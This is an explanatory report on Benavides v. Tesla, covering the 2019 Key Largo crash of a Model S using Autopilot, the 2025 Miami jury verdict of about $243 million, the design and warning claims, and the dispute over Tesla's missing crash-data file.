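# Benavides v. Tesla: the 2025 verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash

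## What happened in Key Largo, and what did the jury decide?

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a product-liability lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance features engaged when he ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

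The two sides agree on much of what happened in the car. Before the trial, Tesla asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim without a jury when no important fact is in dispute. Judge Beth Bloom granted the request only in part. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), separates the agreed facts from the contested ones. The account of the car and the crash below follows that order unless another source is named.

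### The car's features and the driver's duties

Autopilot is Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance features. The two main ones in McGee's car were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC), which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car centred in its lane. With both on, the car controls its own speed and steering until the driver intervenes.

The Model S also had two systems for avoiding collisions. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to an obstacle ahead, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. Both can operate at speeds up to 90 mph, and Tesla's manual gives the warning system a range of up to 525 feet. Tesla said the two systems were part of Autopilot and the plaintiffs said they were not, but nobody disputed that McGee's car had them.

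The Society of Automotive Engineers, whose scale of driving automation the industry uses, classes Autopilot as Level 2. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must decide when to use the system, keep his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road, and brake or steer when needed. A Level 2 car that drives past a stop sign has therefore not necessarily malfunctioned, because stopping at signs is still the driver's job. McGee accepted that he had known this before the crash.

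Tesla reminded drivers of their responsibilities in several ways. Drivers had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen while parked before using it for the first time, and each time they used it after that, the car displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel. A sensor measured the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, the car gave visual and then audible warnings, and after three warnings it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which was called a "strikeout". McGee would get around strikeouts by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive, which restored Autopilot.

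Tesla also warned in its manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. But the software let drivers use it on two-lane county roads, which became one of the plaintiffs' main complaints about the design.

### The crash

Card Sound Road is an undivided, mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-intersection with County Road 905, a few miles from McGee's home. He knew the route well because he made the 100-mile trip from Boca Raton two or three times a week. The crash happened just after 9 p.m., according to the Miami Herald's *Jurors blame Tesla for fatal Florida Keys crash, award victims $242 million*. McGee was on the phone, arranging a flight to a funeral. Benavides Leon and Angulo had parked on a dirt road across the junction, straight ahead of any driver who failed to turn. They had stopped to look at the stars, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla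 to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (2025), an Associated Press report.

McGee had engaged Autopilot, which limited TACC to 45 mph on this kind of road. He then pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. As with ordinary cruise control, pressing the pedal overrides the set speed until the driver lifts his foot.

When a driver overrides TACC for six seconds, the dash displays a message that TACC will not brake. The car's log shows that message at 12:10.314 (minutes and seconds) and the impact about 66 seconds later, at 13:16.427. McGee had already received five audible warnings and one strikeout on this drive, and one more chime would have led to a second strikeout.

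Then he dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it. While he was reaching, the car detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and the emergency brakes did not engage. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot aborted and an alert appeared on the screen. No cause was recorded. McGee was looking at the floor, and at 62 mph a car covers about 150 feet in that time. If he had been looking ahead, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

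The Model S hit the side of the Tahoe and drove it into the couple. The Associated Press reported that the force threw Benavides Leon 75 feet into nearby woods. The Miami Herald put the distance at 80 feet and reported that it took about ten minutes to find her. Angulo had broken bones and a traumatic brain injury.

Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed that Autopilot remains engaged while the driver presses the accelerator by up to 20%, and that McGee never pressed it further, so Autopilot was at least partly on. They still disagreed about whether his foot on the pedal had switched off Autopilot's control of speed, and automatic emergency braking with it. If pressing the pedal disabled braking by design, the car did what Tesla had built it to do, and any fault lies in the design. If it did not, the failure to brake needs another explanation. The log entries alone are not enough to determine whether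 the brakes should have engaged, because a car can detect an object without predicting a collision with it.

McGee blamed himself at once. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," he told the emergency operator, explaining that he had dropped his phone. He told the police the same, adding that he had been using cruise control and that he hit the brakes the minute he sat up. Bloom found that he did not brake before the impact. McGee later acknowledged that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. At the trial he emphasized the car's role more. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified, as quoted by Michigan Public, and he said he had believed it would warn him and brake if it detected something in front of the car.

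### From the crash to the trial

McGee pleaded no contest to careless driving. The Benavides Leon family and Angulo sued him first, and he settled with them for an undisclosed sum. Angulo and Neima Benavides, the dead woman's sister, later told the jury they had not known about Autopilot when they brought that suit, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash, hit with $243M in damages*.

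Neima Benavides sued Tesla in a Florida state court on 22 April 2021, on behalf of her sister's estate. Tesla moved the case to federal court the next month. Angulo filed his own suit in August 2022, and the court consolidated the two. By March 2024 the plaintiffs were making four claims: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. After the verdict, Tesla had to defend itself on the design and warning claims. The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the car, which the two sides disputed throughout the case.

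Such cases had rarely reached a jury. Courts had dismissed many similar suits, and Tesla had settled others, one of them only days before the Miami trial. Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle this case for $60 million, according to a court filing their lawyers made after the verdict (Fortune, 2025).

The trial took three weeks in July 2025, with Bloom presiding. Several days in, the court removed a juror over apparent bias after the defence found the juror's hostile social media posts about Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. In closing, Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith pointed out that McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing, and argued that the difference this time was the dropped phone. Brett Schreiber, for the plaintiffs, conceded that McGee had been negligent but said Tesla shared the blame, because it let drivers use Autopilot while distracted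 and on roads it had not designed the system for. The eight jurors deliberated for about seven hours.

### How the jury divided the money

Florida applies comparative fault to compensatory damages, the money that covers a plaintiff's losses. The jury values the whole loss and gives each responsible party a percentage of the blame, and the defendant owes only its own percentage. In an earlier Florida case against Tesla, over the 2018 death of 18-year-old Barrett Riley in a Model S, a jury valued his parents' loss at $10.5 million. But it put 90% of the fault on Riley, 9% on his father and 1% on Tesla, so Tesla owed $105,000, as PropertyCasualty360 (2022) reported.

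The jury in the Key Largo case valued the losses at $129 million. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a law firm's commentary that cites the verdict form, lists $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for the parents' pain and suffering, with $35 million for the mother and $24 million for the father. Tesla (2025) quotes the reduced sums from the court's judgment in its August motion against the verdict.

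| Plaintiff | Loss as the jury valued it | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Mother of Benavides Leon | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Father of Benavides Leon | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The other 67%, about $86.4 million, is McGee's share. Tesla does not have to cover it. McGee will not pay it under this verdict either, because he was not a defendant, as The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) explained. The plaintiffs have only their earlier settlement with him.

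The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which serve to punish a defendant and deter others. To do so, it had to find clear and convincing evidence that Tesla had committed intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a stricter test than for ordinary liability. The punitive award was against Tesla alone, and Tesla's 33% share of the fault does not reduce it. With the $42.57 million in compensatory damages, the total is $242.57 million, which news outlets have rounded to both $242 million and $243 million. More than four-fifths of that is punitive, and Tesla argues that Florida law and the US Constitution forbid the punitive award or at least require a much smaller one.

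Some early reports gave a much higher figure. KVIA's *Tesla ordered by Florida jury to pay $329 million in Autopilot crash*, a Reuters story, added the full $129 million to the $200 million and so charged Tesla with McGee's share as well. Bloomberg's story, carried by Bloomberg Law as *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) with a correction mark in the headline, gives the correct sum. The $329 million is the jury's valuation of the losses plus punitive damages, so it is the figure to compare with the $345 million the plaintiffs sought. The jury went above the plaintiffs' requests for Angulo and the mother, which were $54 million and $30 million by Tesla's account.

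### In what sense the verdict was a first

The title of Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) is too broad, because in 2022 the Riley jury, also in a federal court in Florida, had already found Tesla partly at fault for a death. That case did not involve Autopilot. Stempel (2022), in *Jury Finds Tesla 1% Negligent in Fatal Model S Crash*, describes a teenager who took a 25 mph curve at 116 mph after his car's speed limiter was deactivated.

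Juries had heard two Autopilot cases before, both in California in 2023, and Tesla won both. In April, a Los Angeles jury rejected the claim of Justine Hsu, who said Autopilot had steered her Model S into a median and injured her face. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers about the system and that driver distraction was to blame, according to Carrier Management (2023). The October case, *Molander v. Tesla*, concerned a fatal crash and was heard in a state court in Riverside. Tesla's lawyer argued that somebody in the car must have turned the steering wheel, as Fortune (2023) reported, and after four days of deliberation the jury sided with the company by nine votes to three. Daily Journal's *Tesla wins defense verdict in nation's 1st Autopilot wrongful death trial* (2023) describes *Molander* as the first such trial, and it has a better claim to be the first than the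 Miami case, which The Express Tribune wrongly described that way.

The Miami jury was the first of three to find against Tesla over Autopilot, and the trial was the first over the system to end in damages, according to Dockery (2025) in *Elon Musk's Tesla ordered to pay $243 million over crash*. The plaintiffs' lawyers also called it the first trial over Autopilot's role in the death of a third party. Hsu was driving her own Tesla, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had no part in choosing or supervising the system. An argument about what Tesla had told its drivers could therefore put more blame on McGee, but none on them.

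Few juries have had the chance to agree or disagree with the Miami verdict. In September 2026, Tesla settled another Autopilot case, over a fatal collision with a fire truck, just before it could go to a jury, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case Right Before A Jury Could Weigh In* (2026).

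## Why could a jury blame Tesla when the driver admitted he was not looking?

Under Florida law an injury can have more than one legal cause, so McGee's admission did not settle whether Tesla was also to blame. The plaintiffs had to show that the car's design or Tesla's warnings were defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in the crash, but it did not have to be the main cause. Tesla denied that either was defective and said that McGee alone caused the crash.

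### What the plaintiffs had to prove

The claims that reached the jury were for strict liability, which depends on the product rather than on how careful the manufacturer was. In its summary judgment order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, plaintiffs must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

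Plaintiffs can rely on either test. The consumer test helped these plaintiffs most because it did not require them to propose an alternative design. They could simply argue that a driver would expect a warning before hitting a parked car. The test also covers foreseeable misuse, so Tesla could not escape liability just by showing that McGee had misused Autopilot. But a manufacturer does not have to build the safest possible product or one that nobody can misuse. Under a Florida statute, juries must also consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, as Tesla stressed in its August 2025 motion against the verdict.

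A manufacturer must warn users about dangers that are neither obvious nor already known to them. To win a failure-to-warn claim, plaintiffs must prove that the warning was inadequate and that the inadequacy caused the injury.

Bloom dismissed two of the four claims, manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, before the trial. A manufacturing defect is an error in making a particular item, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from what Tesla intended. They suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects and asked Bloom to hold off deciding, but she refused. Negligent misrepresentation requires the person suing to have relied on the false statement, and there was no evidence that Benavides Leon or Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said. That left failure to warn and defective design, and the plaintiffs alleged three design defects.

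### No geofencing on Card Sound Road

The first alleged defect was that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road at all. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions it was designed for, and geofencing uses location data to switch a feature off outside that domain. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads and told drivers not to use it where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said Card Sound Road had cyclists, pedestrians, cross traffic and sharp curves, but no central divider.

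Moore argued that Tesla could easily have blocked Autosteer there. The car's navigation system could identify the class and curvature of a road, and Tesla already blocked Autosteer when a seatbelt was unfastened, a door was open or the headlights were off.

Tesla replied that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, had geofencing. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so its maker had to choose the roads carefully. Tesla's system required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and followed lane markings with cameras. Industry guidance also left the driver to decide when to use a Level 2 system. Tesla added that geofencing would have taken a safety feature away from attentive drivers on other roads.

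The comparison with other cars is good evidence that consumers in 2019 did not expect geofencing. It is weaker under the risk-utility test, because one car with geofencing is enough to show that the technology existed. Tesla's point about cameras is hard to reconcile with the 45 mph cap on Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which already depended on the car identifying the type of road.

### Monitoring the driver's hands

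The second alleged defect was in how the car checked that the driver was paying attention. The steering-wheel sensor could detect a hand on the wheel but not where the driver was looking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that owners shared ways to fool the sensor, such as wedging an orange or a water bottle in the wheel.

The car detected McGee's hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds before the crash, while he was groping for the phone. Tesla argued in its defence that a faster hands-off warning would therefore have made no difference. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert on the safety of autonomous systems, considered this reliance on the wheel sensor the flaw. She said a camera trained on his face would have caught the inattention that the sensor missed. Tesla answered that only four cars at the time monitored drivers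 that way.

The car's logs also showed that McGee had been inattentive during the three months he owned it. He had 23 strikeouts, many less than ten minutes apart, and got a warning roughly every ten miles. Autopilot was on for 84% to 91% of his driving time, and after a strikeout he turned it back on in two and a half minutes on average. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

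Moore said Tesla should have suspended Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. Tesla objected that suspensions would have changed when all the later strikeouts happened, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off on the night of the crash. Bloom found this persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. Keeping the lockout in place when a driver shifted into Park would have been a smaller change, and it largely avoids Tesla's objection. McGee had already had a strikeout on that drive, so Autopilot would have been off at the junction.

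Moore also said that the threat of losing Autopilot for a week would have made McGee more careful. He cited an "empirical study" that consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed with Tesla that these conversations hardly amounted to a study, but she allowed the opinion and noted that Tesla had since adopted a seven-day suspension.

### No warning or braking for the parked Tahoe

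The third alleged defect was that the car detected the Tahoe but neither sounded an alarm nor braked. This was the plaintiffs' most intuitive complaint, but their experts had the most trouble supporting it. Cummings concluded from the onboard video that the car had malfunctioned, but she could not say whether automatic emergency braking had failed by itself or Autopilot had suppressed it. Moore acknowledged that he had never given the opinion that emergency braking should have triggered. He thought the system had probably stayed inactive because of the Tahoe's angle, the lighting, the car's speed and a lack of lane information. He argued that a system designed to do nothing in those conditions was defective.

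Tesla said it had designed both collision systems only for approaching another vehicle from behind in the same lane. Federal tests at the time covered the same situation. A system that reacted to objects outside the lane could brake for hazards that did not exist. The company also said the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, so the car would have had to override him.

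Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested whether other cars would have done better. He tested three 2019 models, a Mercedes-Benz S560, a Subaru Legacy and a Volvo S60, in three phases.

| Phase | Conditions | What he tested | Bloom's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daylight, 25 mph, towards the rear of a dummy car in the same lane | Warning and braking | Excluded |
| 2 | Night, about 60 mph, towards the side of a dummy car, then a Tahoe, then a Tahoe partly hidden by road signs | Warning only; the driver steered away 141 feet before the target | Admitted |
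| 3 | Night, McGee's speed, towards the side of a black Tahoe, with the junction's signs and flashing light recreated and a robot driving | Warning and braking | Admitted |

Tesla said none of the test cars could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. Bloom excluded the first phase of Harrington's tests because a slow daytime approach from behind had little to do with this crash. The plaintiffs also objected to the other two phases, partly because Harrington had left the cars' driver-assistance features off. Tesla said this matched McGee's car because he had overridden Autopilot, but the plaintiffs said Autopilot was on. Bloom admitted those two phases and planned to tell the jury about the difference.

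Harrington's results, if the jury accepted them, strongly countered the claim that the car should have stopped by itself, but they had no bearing on the claims about geofencing and driver monitoring. Tesla's argument that no car in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs wanted didn't address those claims either, because one defect that helped cause the crash was enough.

A rough calculation, not taken from either side's evidence, suggests that an alarm might have given McGee time to stop, depending on how quickly he reacted. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second. Cummings found that McGee's car detected the stop sign from 61 metres, or about 200 feet, and in Harrington's layout the Tahoe stood almost 140 feet beyond the sign. The car was therefore about 340 feet, or 3.7 seconds, from the Tahoe. If an alarm had sounded at that moment and McGee had taken 1.5 seconds to react, he would have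 travelled 136 feet before braking. Hard braking on a dry road (at 0.7 g) would have taken another 184 feet, so he would have stopped 20 feet short of the Tahoe. If he had taken two seconds to react, he would have hit it at a little under 25 mph. Automatic braking from the same point would have stopped the car in 184 feet.

An alarm at the stop sign could therefore have prevented the crash or made it much less violent. But the calculation holds only if the car could already detect that it was going to hit something, and Tesla argued that no car in 2019 could reliably do so.

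### What Musk said and what the safety agencies found

Consumers' expectations depend partly on what a company tells them, so the plaintiffs relied heavily on Elon Musk's statements. In September 2016 he said that Tesla's radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking, even if the object was something the car could not recognize, such as an alien spaceship. He also said that braking would probably work better with Autopilot on than off. The next month he said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

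In a 2016 commercial, Tesla also told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the commercial. In a 2017 TED talk, Musk said that in about two years, owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove.

The remark about radar matters most because it concerned braking for obstacles and described a system Tesla was about to offer. The remark about sleeping was a prediction about future cars. Tesla pointed out that Musk had also warned that Autopilot did not account for traffic lights or stop signs.

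All these statements were in the pretrial record, but the jury may not have heard them all. Bloom allowed statements about Autopilot in general and barred those that were clearly about the future or only about fully self-driving cars. Tesla later complained that the plaintiffs had ignored this limit, and the appeal now includes the question of whether Bloom should have admitted any of the statements. There was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's statements or seen the commercial, but they were still relevant because the consumer test concerns what an ordinary buyer would expect, not what McGee believed.

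Two federal agencies had also criticized Autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot order changes. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged. It called steering-wheel force a "poor surrogate" for attention. Tesla did not respond to the recommendations.

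The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive, and that its name was misleading. Tesla responded with a recall in December 2023 but still did not geofence the system. NHTSA then opened a second investigation to determine whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes since the recall.

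The jury saw much less of this than Bloom did. She ruled that federal law barred every part of the NTSB's board reports from the trial, according to Midpage's summary of her ruling, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). She admitted 211 accident reports from NHTSA, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a possible danger. The jury probably also heard NHTSA's criticism of the driver monitoring, because Tesla's motion answered it as part of the plaintiffs' case, noting that NHTSA had reached that view five years after the crash. It is unclear whether the jury heard about the recall. The NTSB's recommendations were better evidence of what Tesla knew when it built McGee's car, but the jury did not see the reports that contained them.

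### Were Tesla's warnings adequate?

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows that it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the question was instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she found that the system's name and Musk's claims left room for doubt. The evidence that drivers were actually confused was weaker. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that the name confused users.

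The manual contained pages of warnings, including one never to depend on automatic emergency braking. Bloom said the wording appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous". McGee had not read the manual, which would normally defeat a claim like this in Florida, since better wording cannot help someone who never sees it. The plaintiffs overcame this by arguing that the manual was hard to find because Tesla provided it only on the touchscreen. A manufacturer can still be liable if a driver misses a warning because of where the manufacturer put it. After the trial, Tesla made a good counterargument, pointing out that McGee had testified that he never read the paper manuals for his other cars either.

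Bloom was less impressed by the messages on the car's display. They told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel but did not mention death or injury, so they were closer to instructions than warnings. Tesla counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash. But the pretrial record shows no alert between the message that TACC would not brake, 66 seconds before impact, and the one that appeared when Autopilot aborted. Most of the five alerts must therefore have come more than a minute before the crash.

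### Would McGee have crashed anyway?

Even if the plaintiffs proved a defect, they had to show that it was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash. McGee's testimony helped both sides. He accepted that the car was not self-driving, that it could not stop in every situation and that driving safely was his job. But he also called Autopilot a "copilot" and said he had expected it to avoid crashes. He thought that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". Bloom saw no contradiction in this and compared McGee to a captain who is responsible for the ship but trusts the first mate to step in.

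Moore and Cummings said that Autopilot had made McGee complacent and that a better design would have kept his attention on the road. Tesla called this speculation. The experts had conceded a good deal:

- Drivers use their phones in cars without Autopilot, and some of them run the same stop sign.
- Blocking Autopilot on Card Sound Road would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator.
- Cummings could only speculate about whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot.
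- McGee had more chance than Tesla to prevent the collision in the final five seconds.

These concessions show that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot, but not that he probably would have. The plaintiffs' best argument was about how long he could look away, not why he picked up the phone. Without Autosteer, a driver who reaches for the floor at 62 mph risks leaving his lane, so he has a strong reason to look up quickly or leave the phone there. Bloom reasoned similarly when she allowed Moore's opinion. The argument was still an inference, because nobody had measured whether drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

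Tesla said that McGee was reckless rather than complacent, since he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and that no extra safeguard would have changed his behaviour. It told Bloom that McGee's share of the blame should have been 100%, or at least much closer to that than the jury's 67%.

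## Did Tesla hide the crash data?

Much of what the jury learned about the car's last seconds came from a file that the car had sent to Tesla within minutes of the crash. During the lawsuit, Tesla said it did not have the file. The plaintiffs called this a cover-up, while Tesla said its search for the file had failed. Before the trial, Judge Bloom ruled that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had withheld the file on purpose.

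### How a Tesla reports a crash

After a crash, the car's Autopilot computer gathers video, sensor readings and system data into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot package. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what normally happens next. The car compresses the package and sends it wirelessly to Tesla, whose system indexes it under the Autopilot computer's ID number. The system then unpacks the files, spreads them across Tesla's servers and labels them with a second number that identifies the trip. Tesla's staff can search for either number to find the data from a particular crash.

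From the unpacked data, Tesla can make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's software detected and what it was planning to do.

The car also has its own copy, which it "unlinks", or marks for deletion, once Tesla's server confirms receipt. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, this is standard practice for Teslas. An unlinked file can often be recovered until the computer overwrites it.

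Thadani and Siddiqui put the crash at 9:14 p.m. Tesla's server logs showed the crash data package in storage from 6:16 p.m. Pacific time, or 9:16 p.m. in Florida, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, quotes the trial transcripts at length but argues the plaintiffs' side.

### The police inquiry in 2019

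Corporal David Riso, who led the Florida Highway Patrol's investigation, asked Tesla for the car's data about a month after the crash. He testified that when he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, the lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to write in it. Tesla then gave him call logs, other infotainment data and a copy of the manual, but not the Autopilot data. Electrek concludes that the lawyer worded the letter to keep the snapshot from the police. The testimony it quotes does not establish this, because it does not show whether the lawyer knew that Tesla had the snapshot.

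In June, Riso took two computers from the wrecked car to a Tesla service centre in Coral Gables, where the lawyer had arranged for a technician to help him. They were the media control unit, which runs the touchscreen, and the Autopilot computer, which held the car's copy of the snapshot. The technician plugged the media unit into another Tesla, copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso the data was corrupted.

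The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Thadani and Siddiqui reported that Tesla withdrew that account after finding contrary evidence, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the inspection. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, testified that switching on the computer had put the snapshot at risk because it starts automatic processes that can include software updates.

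### The search during the lawsuit

The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing cameras and diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It said it had searched for both ID numbers, found nothing, and concluded that the car never sent the snapshot. It also said it could not examine the car's computers because it understood that the highway patrol still had them.

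On 7 March 2024, Magistrate Judge Torres told Tesla to produce any further log data and augmented videos that existed. The two sides could not agree on how to word the written order, so they returned to court on 23 May, where Tesla said it had already produced all the log data it had. In August, the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the highway patrol.

Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' consultant was a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that he would have given the same advice if he had wanted to destroy evidence. After long negotiations, Tesla agreed to terms that let him extract the data himself.

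The two sides inspected the computers together on 30 October 2024. Tesla recovered more log data from the media unit but still produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the entire package, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Greentheonly said he sat in a Starbucks near Miami airport with a copy of the computer's memory and found the key data within minutes. Tesla then admitted that the package had been on its servers all along.

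Electrek dates the recovery to February and March 2025 and Tesla's admission to May 2025. The May date must be wrong, because Bloom's order of 14 April 2025 already mentions the admission. Thadani and Siddiqui date the hacker's discovery to October 2024, which fits the order's account better.

### What the recovered data added

Greentheonly used the data to make an augmented video, which the plaintiffs played to the jury. It showed the car detecting the Tahoe from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also said the newly produced logs, which included two minutes of radar data, would prove that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet.

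The radar data matters to the claim that the car should have warned McGee, because a warning at 350 feet, rather than 170, could have prevented the crash. By the same stopping calculation as before, with 1.5 seconds to react, a driver warned at 350 feet could have stopped about 30 feet short of the Tahoe, while a driver warned at 170 feet would have hit it at about 56 mph. Automatic braking from 170 feet would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. However, a car can detect an object without predicting a collision.

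The car's map data also flagged the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", according to Electrek, and Moore testified that the car had this information but kept Autopilot on. This supported the plaintiffs' geofencing claim, but the flag may have only triggered the 45 mph cap, not forbidden Autosteer. Tesla's August 2025 motion described Card Sound Road as a route it had flagged for reduced speed. Even so, the flag would show that the car could identify the road as needing special treatment.

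Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury the data was "amazingly helpful" to the defence because it proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The data undercut at least one of the plaintiffs' claims. Electrek quotes their lawyer, Brett Schreiber, as saying that the snapshot showed McGee's hands off the wheel, whereas the car had detected them on it.

### Two explanations for the missing file

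The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla received the package and indexed it correctly, and that someone at the company then tried to delete it from the servers. They also accused Tesla of steering the police away from the snapshot and later trying to erase the car's own copy. They said it was "inconceivable" that their expert could access the data when Tesla could not, and pointed out that Tesla was producing augmented videos in two California cases.

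Tesla said it had searched diligently and had been negligent at worst. It said it had never faced such circumstances and had no reason to try the "unconventional and untested" recovery methods of the plaintiffs' consultant. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

A software engineer and manager on Tesla's Autopilot team gave the plaintiffs some of their best evidence. He testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm, summarizes what is probably the same testimony and names the witness as David Shoemaker. According to the firm, he thought someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he did not know how or why. Someone can delete a file deliberately without realizing what it is, so his testimony is compatible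 with both a deliberate deletion and an accident.

Tesla said that even the plaintiffs' experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data, and Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the original file intact. If so, the missing piece was probably the index information that would have led Tesla's staff to the file. Careless record-keeping or a failed attempt to delete the file could have caused that.

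### The sanctions order of April 2025

Rule 37 of the federal court rules lets a judge punish a party that fails to hand over evidence as ordered. The plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, which would have given them a win without a trial. Failing that, they asked the court to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective and unreasonably dangerous, a penalty called issue preclusion. Courts usually impose such severe penalties only if the party acted wilfully or in bad faith, its conduct harmed the other side's case, and a lighter penalty would not be enough.

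On 14 April 2025, Bloom refused both requests. She was not "persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence". She noted that the plaintiffs had pointed to several occasions when Tesla could have searched more carefully, and called its conduct a "negligent failure" to find and produce evidence it had held since the lawsuit began.

Bloom added that the delay had not seriously damaged the plaintiffs' case, so even proof of bad faith would not have justified a default judgment. The plaintiffs had all the data three months before the trial, and they did not claim that their experts lacked time to use it. Issue preclusion would have been almost as harsh as a default judgment, because it would have decided the central question in the case.

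The plaintiffs had still lost time and money because of the delay. Bloom ordered Tesla to pay all their fees and costs, including those of their lawyers and experts, reasonably related to producing, evaluating and testing the snapshot package and the augmented video. Tesla had already offered to cover such expenses, and she acknowledged that it might have paid most or all of them.

Bloom found that the plaintiffs had not proved a cover-up, and she described the burden of proving enough bad faith for a default judgment as "exceptionally high". She made no separate finding on whether Tesla had misled the highway patrol. Tesla later overstated her ruling by telling her she had found there was no cover-up.

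### What the jury heard about it

The sanctions order settled how to penalize Tesla but did not decide what evidence the jury could hear. Bloom ruled on many disputes about evidence two weeks before the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*. None of the ten Tesla requests she considered in that order was specifically about the data. Tesla did ask her to exclude evidence offered to support punitive damages if it concerned conduct that had not harmed the plaintiffs. She refused because Tesla had not identified any particular evidence, but she said that such evidence needed a connection to the plaintiffs' injuries.

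That requirement became important at the end of the trial, according to Tesla's August motion, which is the source for the rulings described here. The plaintiffs had called three witnesses to testify only about the data and had questioned others about it, all to support their claim for punitive damages. After the jury heard this evidence, Bloom ruled it irrelevant to whether Tesla owed punitive damages. Florida law bases them on the conduct that caused the harm, and Tesla had handled the data after the crash.

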